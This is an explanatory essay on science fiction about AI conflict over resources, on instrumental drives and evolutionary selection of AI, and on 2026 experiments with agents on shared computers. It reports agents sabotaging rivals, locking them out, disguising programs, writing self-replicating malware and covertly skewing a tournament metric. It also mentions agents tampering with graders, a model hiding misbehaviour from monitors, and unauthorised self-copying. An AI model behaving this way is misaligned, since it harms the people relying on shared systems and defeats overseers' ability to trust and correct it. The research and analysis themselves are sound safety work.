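# Stories of AI systems in conflict with one another and with people: what they show about loss of control and competition for resources

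## What the stories are about and how a story can count as evidence

Stories about conflict between AI systems are a branch of science fiction in which two or more automated systems compete for something scarce, such as ore, electricity or compute (the processors, memory and running time that an AI system needs to work or to be trained). People depend on the machines or on the same scarce thing, and often on both. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories go to war over raw materials. In other stories the machines join forces instead. In both kinds of story, people are seldom the target, but they are harmed as customers, neighbours or rival users of the same supply.

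In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar argues that machines are evolving much as animals did, and that people already serve them by stoking their furnaces and building their successors. The argument persuades the Erewhonians to destroy most of their machinery. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and the plot that most people now connect with it, in which a company sells artificial workers who rise up and kill almost everyone. Stories of machine conflict owe more to Butler, whose machines have no grievance. These machines spread through selection, the process by which systems that last or copy themselves become common whether or not anyone intended it, and people help them spread because they benefit from doing so.

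In Čapek's plot, loyal robots would have removed the danger. Loyalty is not enough when several systems compete, because each can do exactly what its owner asked and the competition can still harm people caught between them.

### Losing control without a winner

The danger is usually called loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on the active form, in which the systems themselves undermine oversight, for example by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. To do this, a system needs the capability to undermine control and a propensity to use it, which may come from misalignment (goals that differ from those its developers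 or users intended). It also needs an opportunity, which people provide when they connect it to a power grid or a bank and decide what it may do there. In the passive form, people gradually lose control without any system undermining it, because they come to rely on AI for so many decisions and services.

Experts disagree sharply about the active form. Some of those cited by Bengio and colleagues think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that no existing system could bring such a scenario about, but that conclusion needs to be checked again with each generation of models.

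*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control without anyone or anything else gaining it. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so disruption is enough to destroy it. In one of its examples, faking evidence with AI takes little effort and checking it takes a lot, so a court with enough fakes to check can no longer do its work, even though no AI has taken charge of it. Drawing on cybernetics (the study of feedback and regulation), the paper argues that whoever wants to stay in control needs enough capacity to respond to disturbances in time.

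This definition is very wide. It covers a skidding truck and a broken thermostat, which is why Chin and colleagues insist on asking who has lost control, and at what level. But it fits conflict between machines better than the takeover picture does, because two systems that keep wrecking each other's work could leave a town without power without either of them taking over the town. A narrower definition is more practical for comparing stories with events. Under it, people lose control when they can no longer direct, correct or stop a system they depend on, whether or not the system tries to bring this about.

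### From a chess robot to a fight over electricity

It is not obvious why machines with unrelated tasks would compete at all. The standard explanation is the instrumental goal, something that a system seeks because it helps with almost any other aim. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave the classic argument, with a chess-playing robot as the example, and the transcript of the accompanying talk, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), lays out the steps:

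1. The robot picks whichever actions it expects to serve its goal best. Nothing depends on the goal being chess, or on how engineers built the robot.
2. Some actions change the robot itself. A better algorithm improves every later game, so self-improvement is worth a great deal. A careless change could also alter the goal, which gives the robot a reason to work out first exactly what its goal is.
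3. The robot has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Anyone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste fuel, and a rival can profit from the muddle.
4. It protects its goal from change, since a later version that no longer valued chess would not play any.
5. It resists shutdown, because a robot that is off wins no games.
6. It acquires space, time, energy and matter, because more of these help with nearly every goal. Harm to others does not count as a cost unless someone has written it into the goal.

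The sixth step introduces conflict. A follow-up, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), says the robot needs computing resources for its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. If a second robot ran on the same computers with the goal of playing draughts, their needs would overlap and neither would have a reason for restraint, even if they didn't dislike each other. Omohundro also allows an exception to the fourth step, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. In a conflict, a system may gain by adding a desire for retribution to its own goals and letting its rivals see the change, because the threat then deters them. Competition could therefore make a machine more dangerous than it was when its designers finished it.

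*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a reason why survival, resources and information appear on every list of instrumental goals: each increases a system's power to achieve whatever it is after. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the inference from "power would help this system reach its goal" to "this system will pursue power". A related gap appears in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026): a system may have several goals, and what serves one may not serve the whole set. A chess robot that also gives weight to its owner's instructions has a reason to stay on and a reason to switch off, and which one prevails depends on their weights. Omohundro had allowed for this by describing the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The argument for instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to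 look for competition among single-minded systems with weak constraints, but it doesn't show how common such systems are.

### The objection from fictional evidence

Nobody had built the chess robot in 2008, so it was fiction, and a well-known objection applies to it as much as to any novel. The objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of catastrophe from advanced AI for longer than almost anyone, so it does not reflect doubt about the danger. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, grants that nobody believes the films. People did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. But he argues that they reason as if the events had happened on another planet, and then ask whether history will repeat itself. He describes making this mistake himself when he indignantly explained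 that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had seemed weak only because he had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character did not exist.

Stories are weak evidence partly because writers choose events that make good plots. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity dies out suddenly and without warning would not be much fun to watch. Counting stories does not remove this bias. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) used a language model to tag the reasons for bad decisions by fictional machines in 13,058 moments from 783 works. Misread instructions were the most common reason, at 14.8%, followed by conflicting goals at 11.9%, while self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%. If the tags are right, this is a mildly surprising finding about science fiction, but it is no guide to how real machines fail, because writers chose every case in the sample.

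A novelist also cannot write "I don't know". Yudkowsky parodies a story that tries, in which the hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. A real plot has to follow one possible future and fill it with details, and a short label such as "*The Matrix*" then makes hundreds of separate guesses look like a single claim. He calls the question of whether AI will put people in capsules a 100-bit proposition. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so 100 bits single out one in roughly 10<sup>30</sup>. The figure is rhetorical, but he is right that most of the work lies in finding a possibility that deserves attention, and anyone who starts from a film has skipped that work.

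A story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. For example, a plot might have five steps: a company gives an AI system a badly chosen goal, the system takes over extra computers, a rival's system does the same, the operators fail to stop either, and a hospital loses power. If each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the plot has held so far falls from 80% after the first step to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33%. The story is then about twice as likely to fail somewhere as to come true. Five more steps of the same kind would reduce its chance to 11%.

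Adding detail to a story can never make it more probable, but it makes the story feel more real, and expertise does little to prevent this. In 1982 psychologists asked one group, mostly professional forecasters, how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, 0.47% against 0.14%, even though its scenario included the suspension of relations and also required an invasion.

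This arithmetic gives the sceptic only limited support. The 33% applies to one plot, and other routes may lead to the same ending, so the ending can be likely even if each route is unlikely. For example, if ten independent routes each had a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurred would be about 40%. The exact number means little, because real routes share causes and are not independent.

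### What a story can still do

The best-known reply to Yudkowsky, Wei Dai's *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010), accepts most of this. It holds that fiction can provide insight but not evidence. A perfect reasoner would not need insight, because it would already have worked out everything that follows from what it knows. People, however, overlook possibilities that never occurred to them, and a story can bring one to their attention. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, turns a similar idea into a rule. Fiction may suggest a hypothesis but never counts as evidence for it, and the hypothesis is kept only if two independent lines of research support it.

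A story can refute the claim that a machine with a harmless goal cannot hurt anybody, because one coherent counterexample is enough, even if it is improbable. A story can also expose an unnoticed assumption, such as that somebody will always be able to switch the machine off. But a step in a story may hold only because the plot would stop without it. A fair test is to retell the mechanism without the characters and scenery and see whether each step still follows. The chess robot does fairly well on this test, apart from the gaps that its critics have found, while plenty of novels do worse.

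Philosophers disagree about whether narrative detail helps or harms a reader's judgment. De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction*, think that long, emotional narratives with seemingly irrelevant details let readers appraise the consequences of an idea better than a bare thought experiment can. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* argues that a good experiment, real or imagined, leaves out exactly the variables that fiction puts in, so fiction should bias its readers more. The two positions may be less opposed than they look. Detail plausibly helps a reader see who would suffer in a blackout, and how, but it makes the same reader worse at judging whether the blackout will happen.

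### Four questions for every case

If vividness is no guide, the remedy is to take each story apart and examine the pieces separately. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, do this for catastrophe in general. They ask for a separate explanation of the initiating failure, its spread, the failure of the barrier that should have stopped it, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. None of these requires a malevolent machine. For conflicts over resources, four plainer questions do similar work:

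- **What starts the conflict?** It may be an instrumental goal, a badly worded instruction, a rivalry between owners, or a fault that no system was pursuing.
- **What is contested?** Ore, electricity, compute and money behave differently. Some run out, some only become dearer, and people need some of them as much as machines do.
- **Why can people not stop it?** They may lack the technical means, or notice too late. They may also have the means and be unable to afford using them, because they depend on the system they would have to turn off.
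- **How are they harmed?** A direct attack is one possibility. Loss of a service, a price they cannot pay and a slow loss of influence are others.

A writer can make up the answers to all four questions in a story. For a real event, the answers have to come from logs, meter readings and investigations. As Sienicki and Sienicki warn about their own chain, evidence for one link is not evidence for the others. A real system that took processors it was not meant to have would match many stories on the second question but might match none on the third.

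## Factories at war over raw materials: "Autofac" and The Invincible

In Dick's "Autofac", whose text appears in full in Fandom's *Autofac (short story)*, machines strip a continent of minerals and then bomb one another, without intending people any harm. An Institute of Applied Cybernetics set up a worldwide network of automatic factories early in a nuclear war, five years before the story opens. The war is now over, and driverless trucks still bring milk, clothing and razor blades to the survivors' settlements, but the knowledge of how to give the factories orders was lost in the fighting. Although each factory keeps to its own territory, nobody set a limit for the network as a whole, and it has already used up half a dozen basic minerals that the survivors would need to rebuild any industry of their own.

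### A shutdown rule that can never apply

The settlers first try to get the network's attention. Three men smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They put the cartons back on the truck, which tips them off again. Finally they spit out the milk with a show of disgust and write on the complaint form that it is "pizzled", a word they have just made up. The factory has no record of the word, so it sends a talking machine to investigate, and the settlers ask the machine to shut the network down.

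The network in "Autofac" will stop when its output merely duplicates what others produce. Its constant sampling finds no outside production, so deliveries continue. But the settlers can't start a dairy, because there are no cows left and the network controls all the equipment for making synthetic milk. The rule tests whether people still need the network by checking for outside production, which the network itself prevents.

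The rule is understandable, since an engineer who feared that the factories might stop too early, while people were still starving, could easily have written it. It would have worked if the network had also had instructions to hand over some equipment on request. This omission did no harm while the Institute could still command the factories, and it became permanent only when nobody was left to correct it. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, the factories have no stake in continuing and would stop if the condition were met, but the settlers still cannot stop them.

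### What the war costs the people who start it

The talking machine mentions that raw materials are running low, which gives the settlers' adviser, O'Neill, an idea. Crews from different factories ignore each other as long as they are looking for different things, so the settlers check their unfilled orders to find factories short of the same material. Detroit and Pittsburgh both lack tungsten, and their search areas overlap. The settlers pile up all the tungsten they can find, including cutting tools and surgical instruments, at a spot equally far from both. Pittsburgh's carts have almost cleared the heap when a machine from Detroit rams the leading cart. Both factories send reinforcements, then send guns, and then recruit allies.

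Deliveries stop at once. Thirteen months later the settlers wear coarse homemade cloth and move goods by horse and cart, and their houses are falling apart. A flying bomb from San Francisco destroys the Kansas City factory, which had supplied the settlers and had no part in the original clash over tungsten. The settlers go in to salvage machinery, but most of it has fused into slag, and they have no hoists to lift out the rest. Deep below, a sealed production line is still running. It shoots pellets across the countryside, and each one releases microscopic machines that start to build a miniature factory.

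The settlers had a good reason to act, since the network was using up raw materials they would need later. Their mistake was to plan its defeat without arranging another source of milk and other goods, when the warring factories were their only suppliers. They also couldn't stop the war once they had started it, as O'Neill realises on the first night. Setting one machine against another gives people no more control than they had before, though it is tempting when neither will take orders.

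Dick had already tried a harsher version of the idea in "Second Variety" (1953). Underground factories turn out small bladed robots for a war between the Soviet Union and the United Nations, then develop new models without human help. Some of these imitate a wounded soldier or a boy with a teddy bear so that real soldiers will let them into a bunker. At the end, the main character notices that one model carries a bomb made to destroy the other models, although nobody ordered the weapons to fight one another. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats this story and "Autofac" as one line of thought about automated production, which "Second Variety" extends to warfare.

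### Too stupid to stop, too clever to beat

Robin Murphy, a roboticist, objects in *Autofac (short story, streaming episode)* (2018) that Dick's factories are both mindless and highly adaptable. Murphy finds it plausible that mindless factories would go on producing after a war had killed most of their customers. But the same factories adapt so well that neither physical attacks nor cyberattacks can stop them. Murphy thinks this unlikely for any factory, and not believable at all for one too dumb to notice that it is overproducing.

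Murphy's real-life example of overproduction is Saginaw Vanguard, a General Motors plant that opened in 1982 and relied mainly on robots. It ran very well and won awards, but it closed in 1992 because people were not buying the cars that used its parts. Managers had to judge whether anyone wanted the parts the robots made, and they could close the plant if nobody did. Dick's settlers have the robots but no managers who can close the factories.

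The obvious reply to Murphy is that competence can be narrow. A chess program can beat any grandmaster without being able to detect that its opponent has left. Likewise, engineers could give a factory many ways to repair damage but only one fixed rule for stopping. When O'Neill short-circuits the Chicago factory's fence, the factory builds a better one, which requires only skill at building fences. The factories also don't overproduce in quite the way Murphy describes. They measure demand and correctly determine that the settlers need milk, but they have no way to register that people would rather make it themselves.

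The reply works less well for the war. To find allies, a factory has to predict what other factories will do, and a machine that can do this ought to be able to understand that a war has ended. The reply is even weaker for present-day AI agents, because a system built on a language model would understand the settlers' request immediately. If it carried on regardless, the reason would have to be its goals or its instructions, and a retelling of "Autofac" with current technology would need to supply that reason.

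### Copying without understanding

The same complaint could be made about the seeds, since a factory that builds copies of itself sounds cleverer still. But copying does not require understanding, as the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out in lectures in the late 1940s, which appeared after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). His machine has four parts:

- a constructor, which reads a coded description and builds whatever it describes from parts lying nearby;
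- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, which runs the constructor and then the copier, and places the duplicate inside the new machine;
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a text to copy. This avoids an apparent infinite regress, in which every plan would have to contain a plan of itself. It also makes inheritance possible. If a random error changes the description, the next machine is built differently and passes the change on. Most errors would wreck the machine, but one that made it copy itself faster would spread.

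Dick's seeds would have a far harder job than von Neumann's machine, which had ready-made parts all around it. They would have to find ore, refine it and make every component from scratch. Software is much closer to von Neumann's case, because when a program copies itself onto another computer, the memory, processor and operating system are already there.

### The planet where the simple machines won

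Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) begins roughly where "Autofac" ends, with self-reproducing machines that nobody directs. The crew of the spaceship Invincible land on the desert planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, whose crew lost their memories and died with full food stores. The expedition's biologist, Lauda, thinks it likely that a ship from another civilisation came down there millions of years earlier and that its machines outlived its crew. In his account, the machines repaired and copied themselves, adapted to the planet, competed for energy and materials, and destroyed the native life on land.

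In *The Invincible*, large, complicated machines have lost to tiny metal "flies" that run on sunlight. The explorers at first mistake the ruins of the larger machines for a city. A single fly can do almost nothing, but when disturbed, the flies gather into clouds whose magnetic fields can erase the memory of a human brain or a computer. The expedition sends out its most powerful robot, armed with an antimatter cannon, and the cloud scrambles its controls so badly that the crew have to destroy the robot before it kills them. Rohan, the officer who later searches on foot for missing men, comes to think that people should leave the planet alone.

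In Lem's account, a large, intelligent machine needs more energy and spare parts, so its intelligence is an advantage only while it brings in more than the machine consumes. A swarm can lose ten thousand flies with little effect. The settlers in "Autofac" could at least argue with a factory representative, but the swarm has no representative, no stopping rule and no central part that anyone could switch off. The explorers are casualties of a defence that evolved against other machines, and the swarm isn't pursuing them.

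Lem chose which machines won, and within the novel Lauda's history is only a hypothesis. But a similar contest has since taken place inside a computer.

### Tierra

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processor time. He described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray wrote one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself, and released it into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The copies took turns using the processor. Random errors occasionally altered the programs, and when the memory was nearly full, a routine called the reaper deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most mistakes.

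Ray wrote only the first program, and its competitors evolved from it. Programs of 45 instructions had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' copying code instead, as parasites. Some hosts became resistant. Others became hyper-parasites, which copied themselves using the processor time of any parasite that tried to run their code. Programs that could copy themselves only in groups evolved later, followed by cheats that exploited the groups. The shortest independent program had 22 instructions and copied itself nearly six times as fast as Ray's original.

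These programs had no goals and could not plan, so Tierra is good evidence that selection alone can produce theft and defence among machines. The programs took compute from one another, and AI agents also fought over compute on shared computers in 2026. Tierra is weaker support for Lem's belief that small and simple designs win, because small programs won partly as a result of a setting that Ray chose. He could set how processor time depended on a program's length. Short programs had an advantage when every program got an equal slice of time, but not when slices were proportional to length. No program in Tierra developed into a general intelligence or could leave the simulation.

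### Does competition favour selfish AI?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to commercial AI. It relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones and drop those that sell badly.

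Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options. If it also earns more, competitors will copy it. Companies that insist on careful human supervision lose business to those that do not. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* takes this kind of market displacement much further. Hendrycks adds that AI generations can be very short, so a slight advantage could spread through a population quickly.

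The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses as the general form of this reasoning, shows where the argument could fail. It divides the change in the average of any trait into two terms:

*change in the average = covariance between the trait and relative copying success + average change between originals and their copies (weighted by the number of copies)*

Suppose that half of all AI systems have a selfish trait, and that each of them leaves 1.2 copies for every copy left by a system without it. The covariance term then raises their share from 50% to about 54.5% in one generation. If developers retrain each new generation and remove the trait from one in ten of the copies that have it, the share instead falls to about 49% after one generation and eventually settles at 40%. If the trait is harder to spot and developers remove it from only one in twenty, the share settles at 70%. To eliminate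 the trait, they would have to remove it from more than one in six. These numbers are invented, but they show that selection for selfishness and correction by developers can operate at the same time, and that the outcome depends heavily on how often developers can detect the trait.

### The case for domestication

Critics of Hendrycks dispute both terms. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum. Evolution in the wild works mostly through small, undirected changes that pass from parent to offspring. AI developers make large changes on purpose, borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes start from scratch. Boudry and Friederich compare this with the domestication of animals, in which a breeder can select for docility. Even intense competition among breeders produces fierce dogs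 only if customers want them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive. It identifies flattery as the danger, because flattery confirms people in unrealistic or extreme beliefs. This fits the present market fairly well. But a system that flatters its users has also learned a behavior that gets it copied, which is some cause for concern.

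Boudry and Friederich grant that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, so they disagree with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* mostly about how close that is. *Evolvable AI* separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Regis III and Tierra are both examples of the ecosystem scenario.

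Müller and his co-authors also think that the comparison with farm animals is misleading. Farmers selected sheep and cattle for wool and milk, which have little to do with how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may narrow the cognitive gap that human control depends on. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that decades of selection have made chess computers superhuman without making them harder to control. That is true, but chess computers act only on a chessboard, so they are weak evidence about agents that can run programs and rent servers. Boudry makes a better point about downloadable models that anyone may modify. The many users who modify them are still breeders, and because their tastes differ, it is less likely that every lineage will converge on the same selfish type.

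### When breeders choose by appearances

People can select only for what they can observe. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much compute each successor receives. The model therefore grants the main premise of the domestication argument, that people fully control reproduction. Even so, if deceiving the evaluators brings a system more compute than its ability alone would, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating compute by objective performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgment. This would help only if the systems could not tamper with the scoring. In one OpenAI evaluation in 2026, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

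*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) includes that evaluation among its examples and examines when selection would favour AI that helps people. In their model, a helpful system devotes some of its resources to people, while a self-directed one devotes everything to copying itself and so grows faster in normal times. But related systems share software and hardware, so a single fault can disable many at once, and people then choose which to restore.

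Made-up numbers show how this can reverse the result. Suppose self-directed systems double in each ordinary generation and helpful ones grow by a factor of 1.6. Every fifth generation, a shared failure strikes. Only 10% of the self-directed systems survive, but people restore 80% of the helpful ones. Over five generations, the self-directed systems grow by a factor of 1.6 and the helpful ones by about 5.2. If the self-directed systems learn to restore 80% of their own number, they grow by a factor of 12.8 instead, and being helpful becomes a disadvantage.

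Lo and Zhao find two conditions under which selection favours AI systems that are not helpful at all. This happens when people are too poor at telling helpful systems from the rest, even if the systems cannot recover by themselves. It also happens when AI can restore itself well enough compared with what people can offer, even if people judge perfectly. The network in "Autofac" easily meets the second condition. It sends out its own repair teams and later its own seeds, so the settlers' approval has no effect on which factories survive.

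People's incentives can also fail. Checking which systems deserve support takes effort but benefits everyone, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Harsher penalties are not a reliable substitute for checking, because when evaluation is imperfect, they can make evasion more rewarding than compliance. Lo and Zhao point to a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised misbehaviour visible in a model's written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

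The results of Harris and of Lo and Zhao depend on their assumptions, and it is still an open question which of those assumptions real AI development meets. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most important selection pressure on today's strongest systems is training, which adjusts a model towards an objective its developers chose. Replacement by users and developers after release may come to matter more. For now this supports Boudry and Friederich, because people choose both the objective and the replacement, even if they judge the results imperfectly.

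In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) offer more direct evidence that the situation could change. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto machines without permission. They concede that these abilities did not come from evolution. Self-copying used to be the requirement for an ecosystem that was hardest to imagine outside fiction, but an ecosystem also needs inherited variation and many generations of competition.

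If such a population established itself, both sides expect it to be hard to eradicate, because every imperfect attempt would spare the copies best at evading it, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. Boudry expects a long stalemate like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. This improves on O'Neill's plan in one important way, because the hunters would take orders from people. The fighting could still disrupt other programs on the same computers, so it would matter whose computers they were and what else they were running.

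It would help to know in advance when breeding is turning into an ecosystem, but Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators have no measurable way to tell the two apart. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, as well as the model's own abilities. The factories in "Autofac" would have failed such an assessment long before anyone piled up the tungsten, because they already repaired and replaced themselves without anyone's permission.

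## AI agents in conflict on shared computers, 2026

Dick's settlers started a war between two factories by leaving out one heap of tungsten that both would come looking for. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar experiment with software. Researchers at the company, which makes the Claude models, gave three AI agents (systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as running programs, to reach a goal) incompatible orders about one program and watched them for four hours.

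The program was a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server and answers requests. It was written in Python and sat on a shared virtual machine, a simulated computer that behaves like a separate physical one. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine and had orders to rewrite the backend in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At the start, no agent knew that the others existed. The agents had administrator powers on the shared machine, so any of them could lock the others out. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, using three copies of that model each time.

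### How the agents came to see enemies

Under these orders, any agent that did its job undid the work of the other two. An agent that installed its Rust version would later find a TypeScript version running instead. Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose.

The assumption was wrong, but a fairly sensible reasoner could arrive at it. Suppose an agent considers only two explanations for its missing program, an accident and a saboteur, and starts out 95% confident that nobody is sabotaging it. If accidents remove a program 2% of the time and saboteurs remove it 90% of the time, one disappearance raises the probability of sabotage from 5% to about 70%. Suppose the agent also considers a colleague with conflicting orders, who would remove the program as reliably as a saboteur, and gives this explanation a starting probability of 20%, taken from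 the share for accidents. The same disappearance then leaves sabotage at about 19% and puts the colleague at 75%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how an agent can weigh its evidence correctly and still go wrong if it doesn't consider the true explanation.

Once one agent retaliated, the others had real evidence of hostility. The agents stopped one another's programs, then wrote scripts to do so repeatedly. They also disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own programs as routine system tools or as a rival's work. Anthropic describes some of the code as self-replicating malware.

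The agents' orders did not mention rivals or survival. But a rewritten backend is of no use unless it stays in service, so each agent had a reason to protect its own program and disable the others. This is a small example of Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, except that more computing resources would not have been enough to end the conflict. The agents were fighting over which version the shared machine would run, so a second server would have helped only if somebody had allowed them to run two backends.

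### Force, passivity or truce

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way out. The remaining runs never settled.

Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or, in dozens of cases, without a settlement. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

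The truces began when an agent worked out that the others had conflicting orders and no ill will. Agents then left apologies in the notes that accompany changes to code, removed their malicious programs and asked for a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had "behaved badly" by hiding a program from them.

The 98% figure somewhat overstates how well Mythos 5 behaved, because it measures only how the runs ended. In some runs, an agent won by locking the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models often did this, and concludes that skill at carrying out tasks doesn't produce goodwill towards other agents. A more capable agent can also use force sooner. In the experiment an hour's lockout did no harm, but on a hospital's computers it might do a great deal, even if the agent apologised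 afterwards.

In its recorded reasoning, a Mythos Preview agent noted that it could remove the others' access. It held back because it considered this very aggressive and possibly harmful to "real colleagues", though it weighed that concern against an endless conflict that would make the service unusable.

Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament, agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each language and let the winner own the code. In one tournament, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to let the others see it "metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully.

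A tournament is clearly a better way to end a fight than malware, but it is less obviously good for whoever wanted the backend in Go. The losing agents abandoned their instructions because of a contest that no person had approved and whose scoring rule one contestant had skewed. Speed is also only one reason to choose a language. A company might prefer a slower one because its own programmers know it, and nobody in the tournament represented them.

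### Crowding without hostility

In a separate experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents committed no sabotage, but they soon overwhelmed the system by writing small programs that sent requests for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one in 20,000.

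A simple model explains why each agent would do this. Suppose that ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks requests at random, so that each agent gets a tenth of the places. An agent that switches to 30 requests a second sends 30 of the 39 requests and gets about 77% of the places on average. When the other nine do the same, each agent is back to a tenth, but the system must handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. No single agent can fix this by returning to one request a second, because it would then get only one place in 271. This is a plainer case of competition for resources than the fight over the backend, and a limit on how often each agent may send requests would end it.

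Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a programming project, 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name. In repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another simultaneously. A shared resource that can withstand overuse by one agent may run out if hundreds start overusing it at once. Lo and Zhao's model, in which one fault disables many related systems at once, also depends on this kind of similarity.

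Agents can avoid such clashes by working on separate files. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game together over 12 hours. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but these often contradicted one another and few made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the models tested, only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and got most of its work accepted, though every model produced a bad game.

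Researchers outside Anthropic found a similar weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes more than 650 programming tasks for pairs of agents. The researchers chose tasks in which the two agents' work was likely to conflict. The agents could send each other messages but still coordinated poorly. One researcher blamed training, which teaches models to use language well but not socially.

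Agents can work in large numbers without trouble. Anthropic also set 45 agents to search 15 open-source programs for security flaws, with a shared forum for comparing findings. The Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws and developed specialities without interfering with one another. If one of them missed a flaw, the others lost nothing. Trouble came when one agent's success depended on what another did to the same file, queue or server.

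### Cases that nobody designed as a conflict

In the backend experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave the agents incompatible orders and administrator powers, and didn't tell them about one another. The agents came up with the sabotage and the disguises on their own, and later the apologies and the tournaments. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what these models will do in such a position, but it can't show how often they end up in one.

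Anthropic says that behaviour seen in real use inspired the experiment. The system card for Mythos 5, which Anthropic published with the model in June 2026 to describe its abilities and risks, contains one such case. Somebody had accidentally launched several agents in the same workspace, and agents ended their rivals' processes. The case shows that the behaviour in the experiment can also occur when nobody sets it up. A single case is not enough to estimate a rate, which would also require knowing how many agents have shared a workspace without harming each other's work. That number could be very large.

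In a second report from June 2026, one person says that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, cancelled jobs that two other agents were running on shared processors. If the account is accurate, the agents were competing for compute, as in many of the stories. But a single anecdote cannot establish why Codex did it. It may have been freeing the processors for its own job, or it may have taken the other jobs for leftovers that somebody had forgotten to clear. The second explanation is at least as likely, though the work would have been lost either way.

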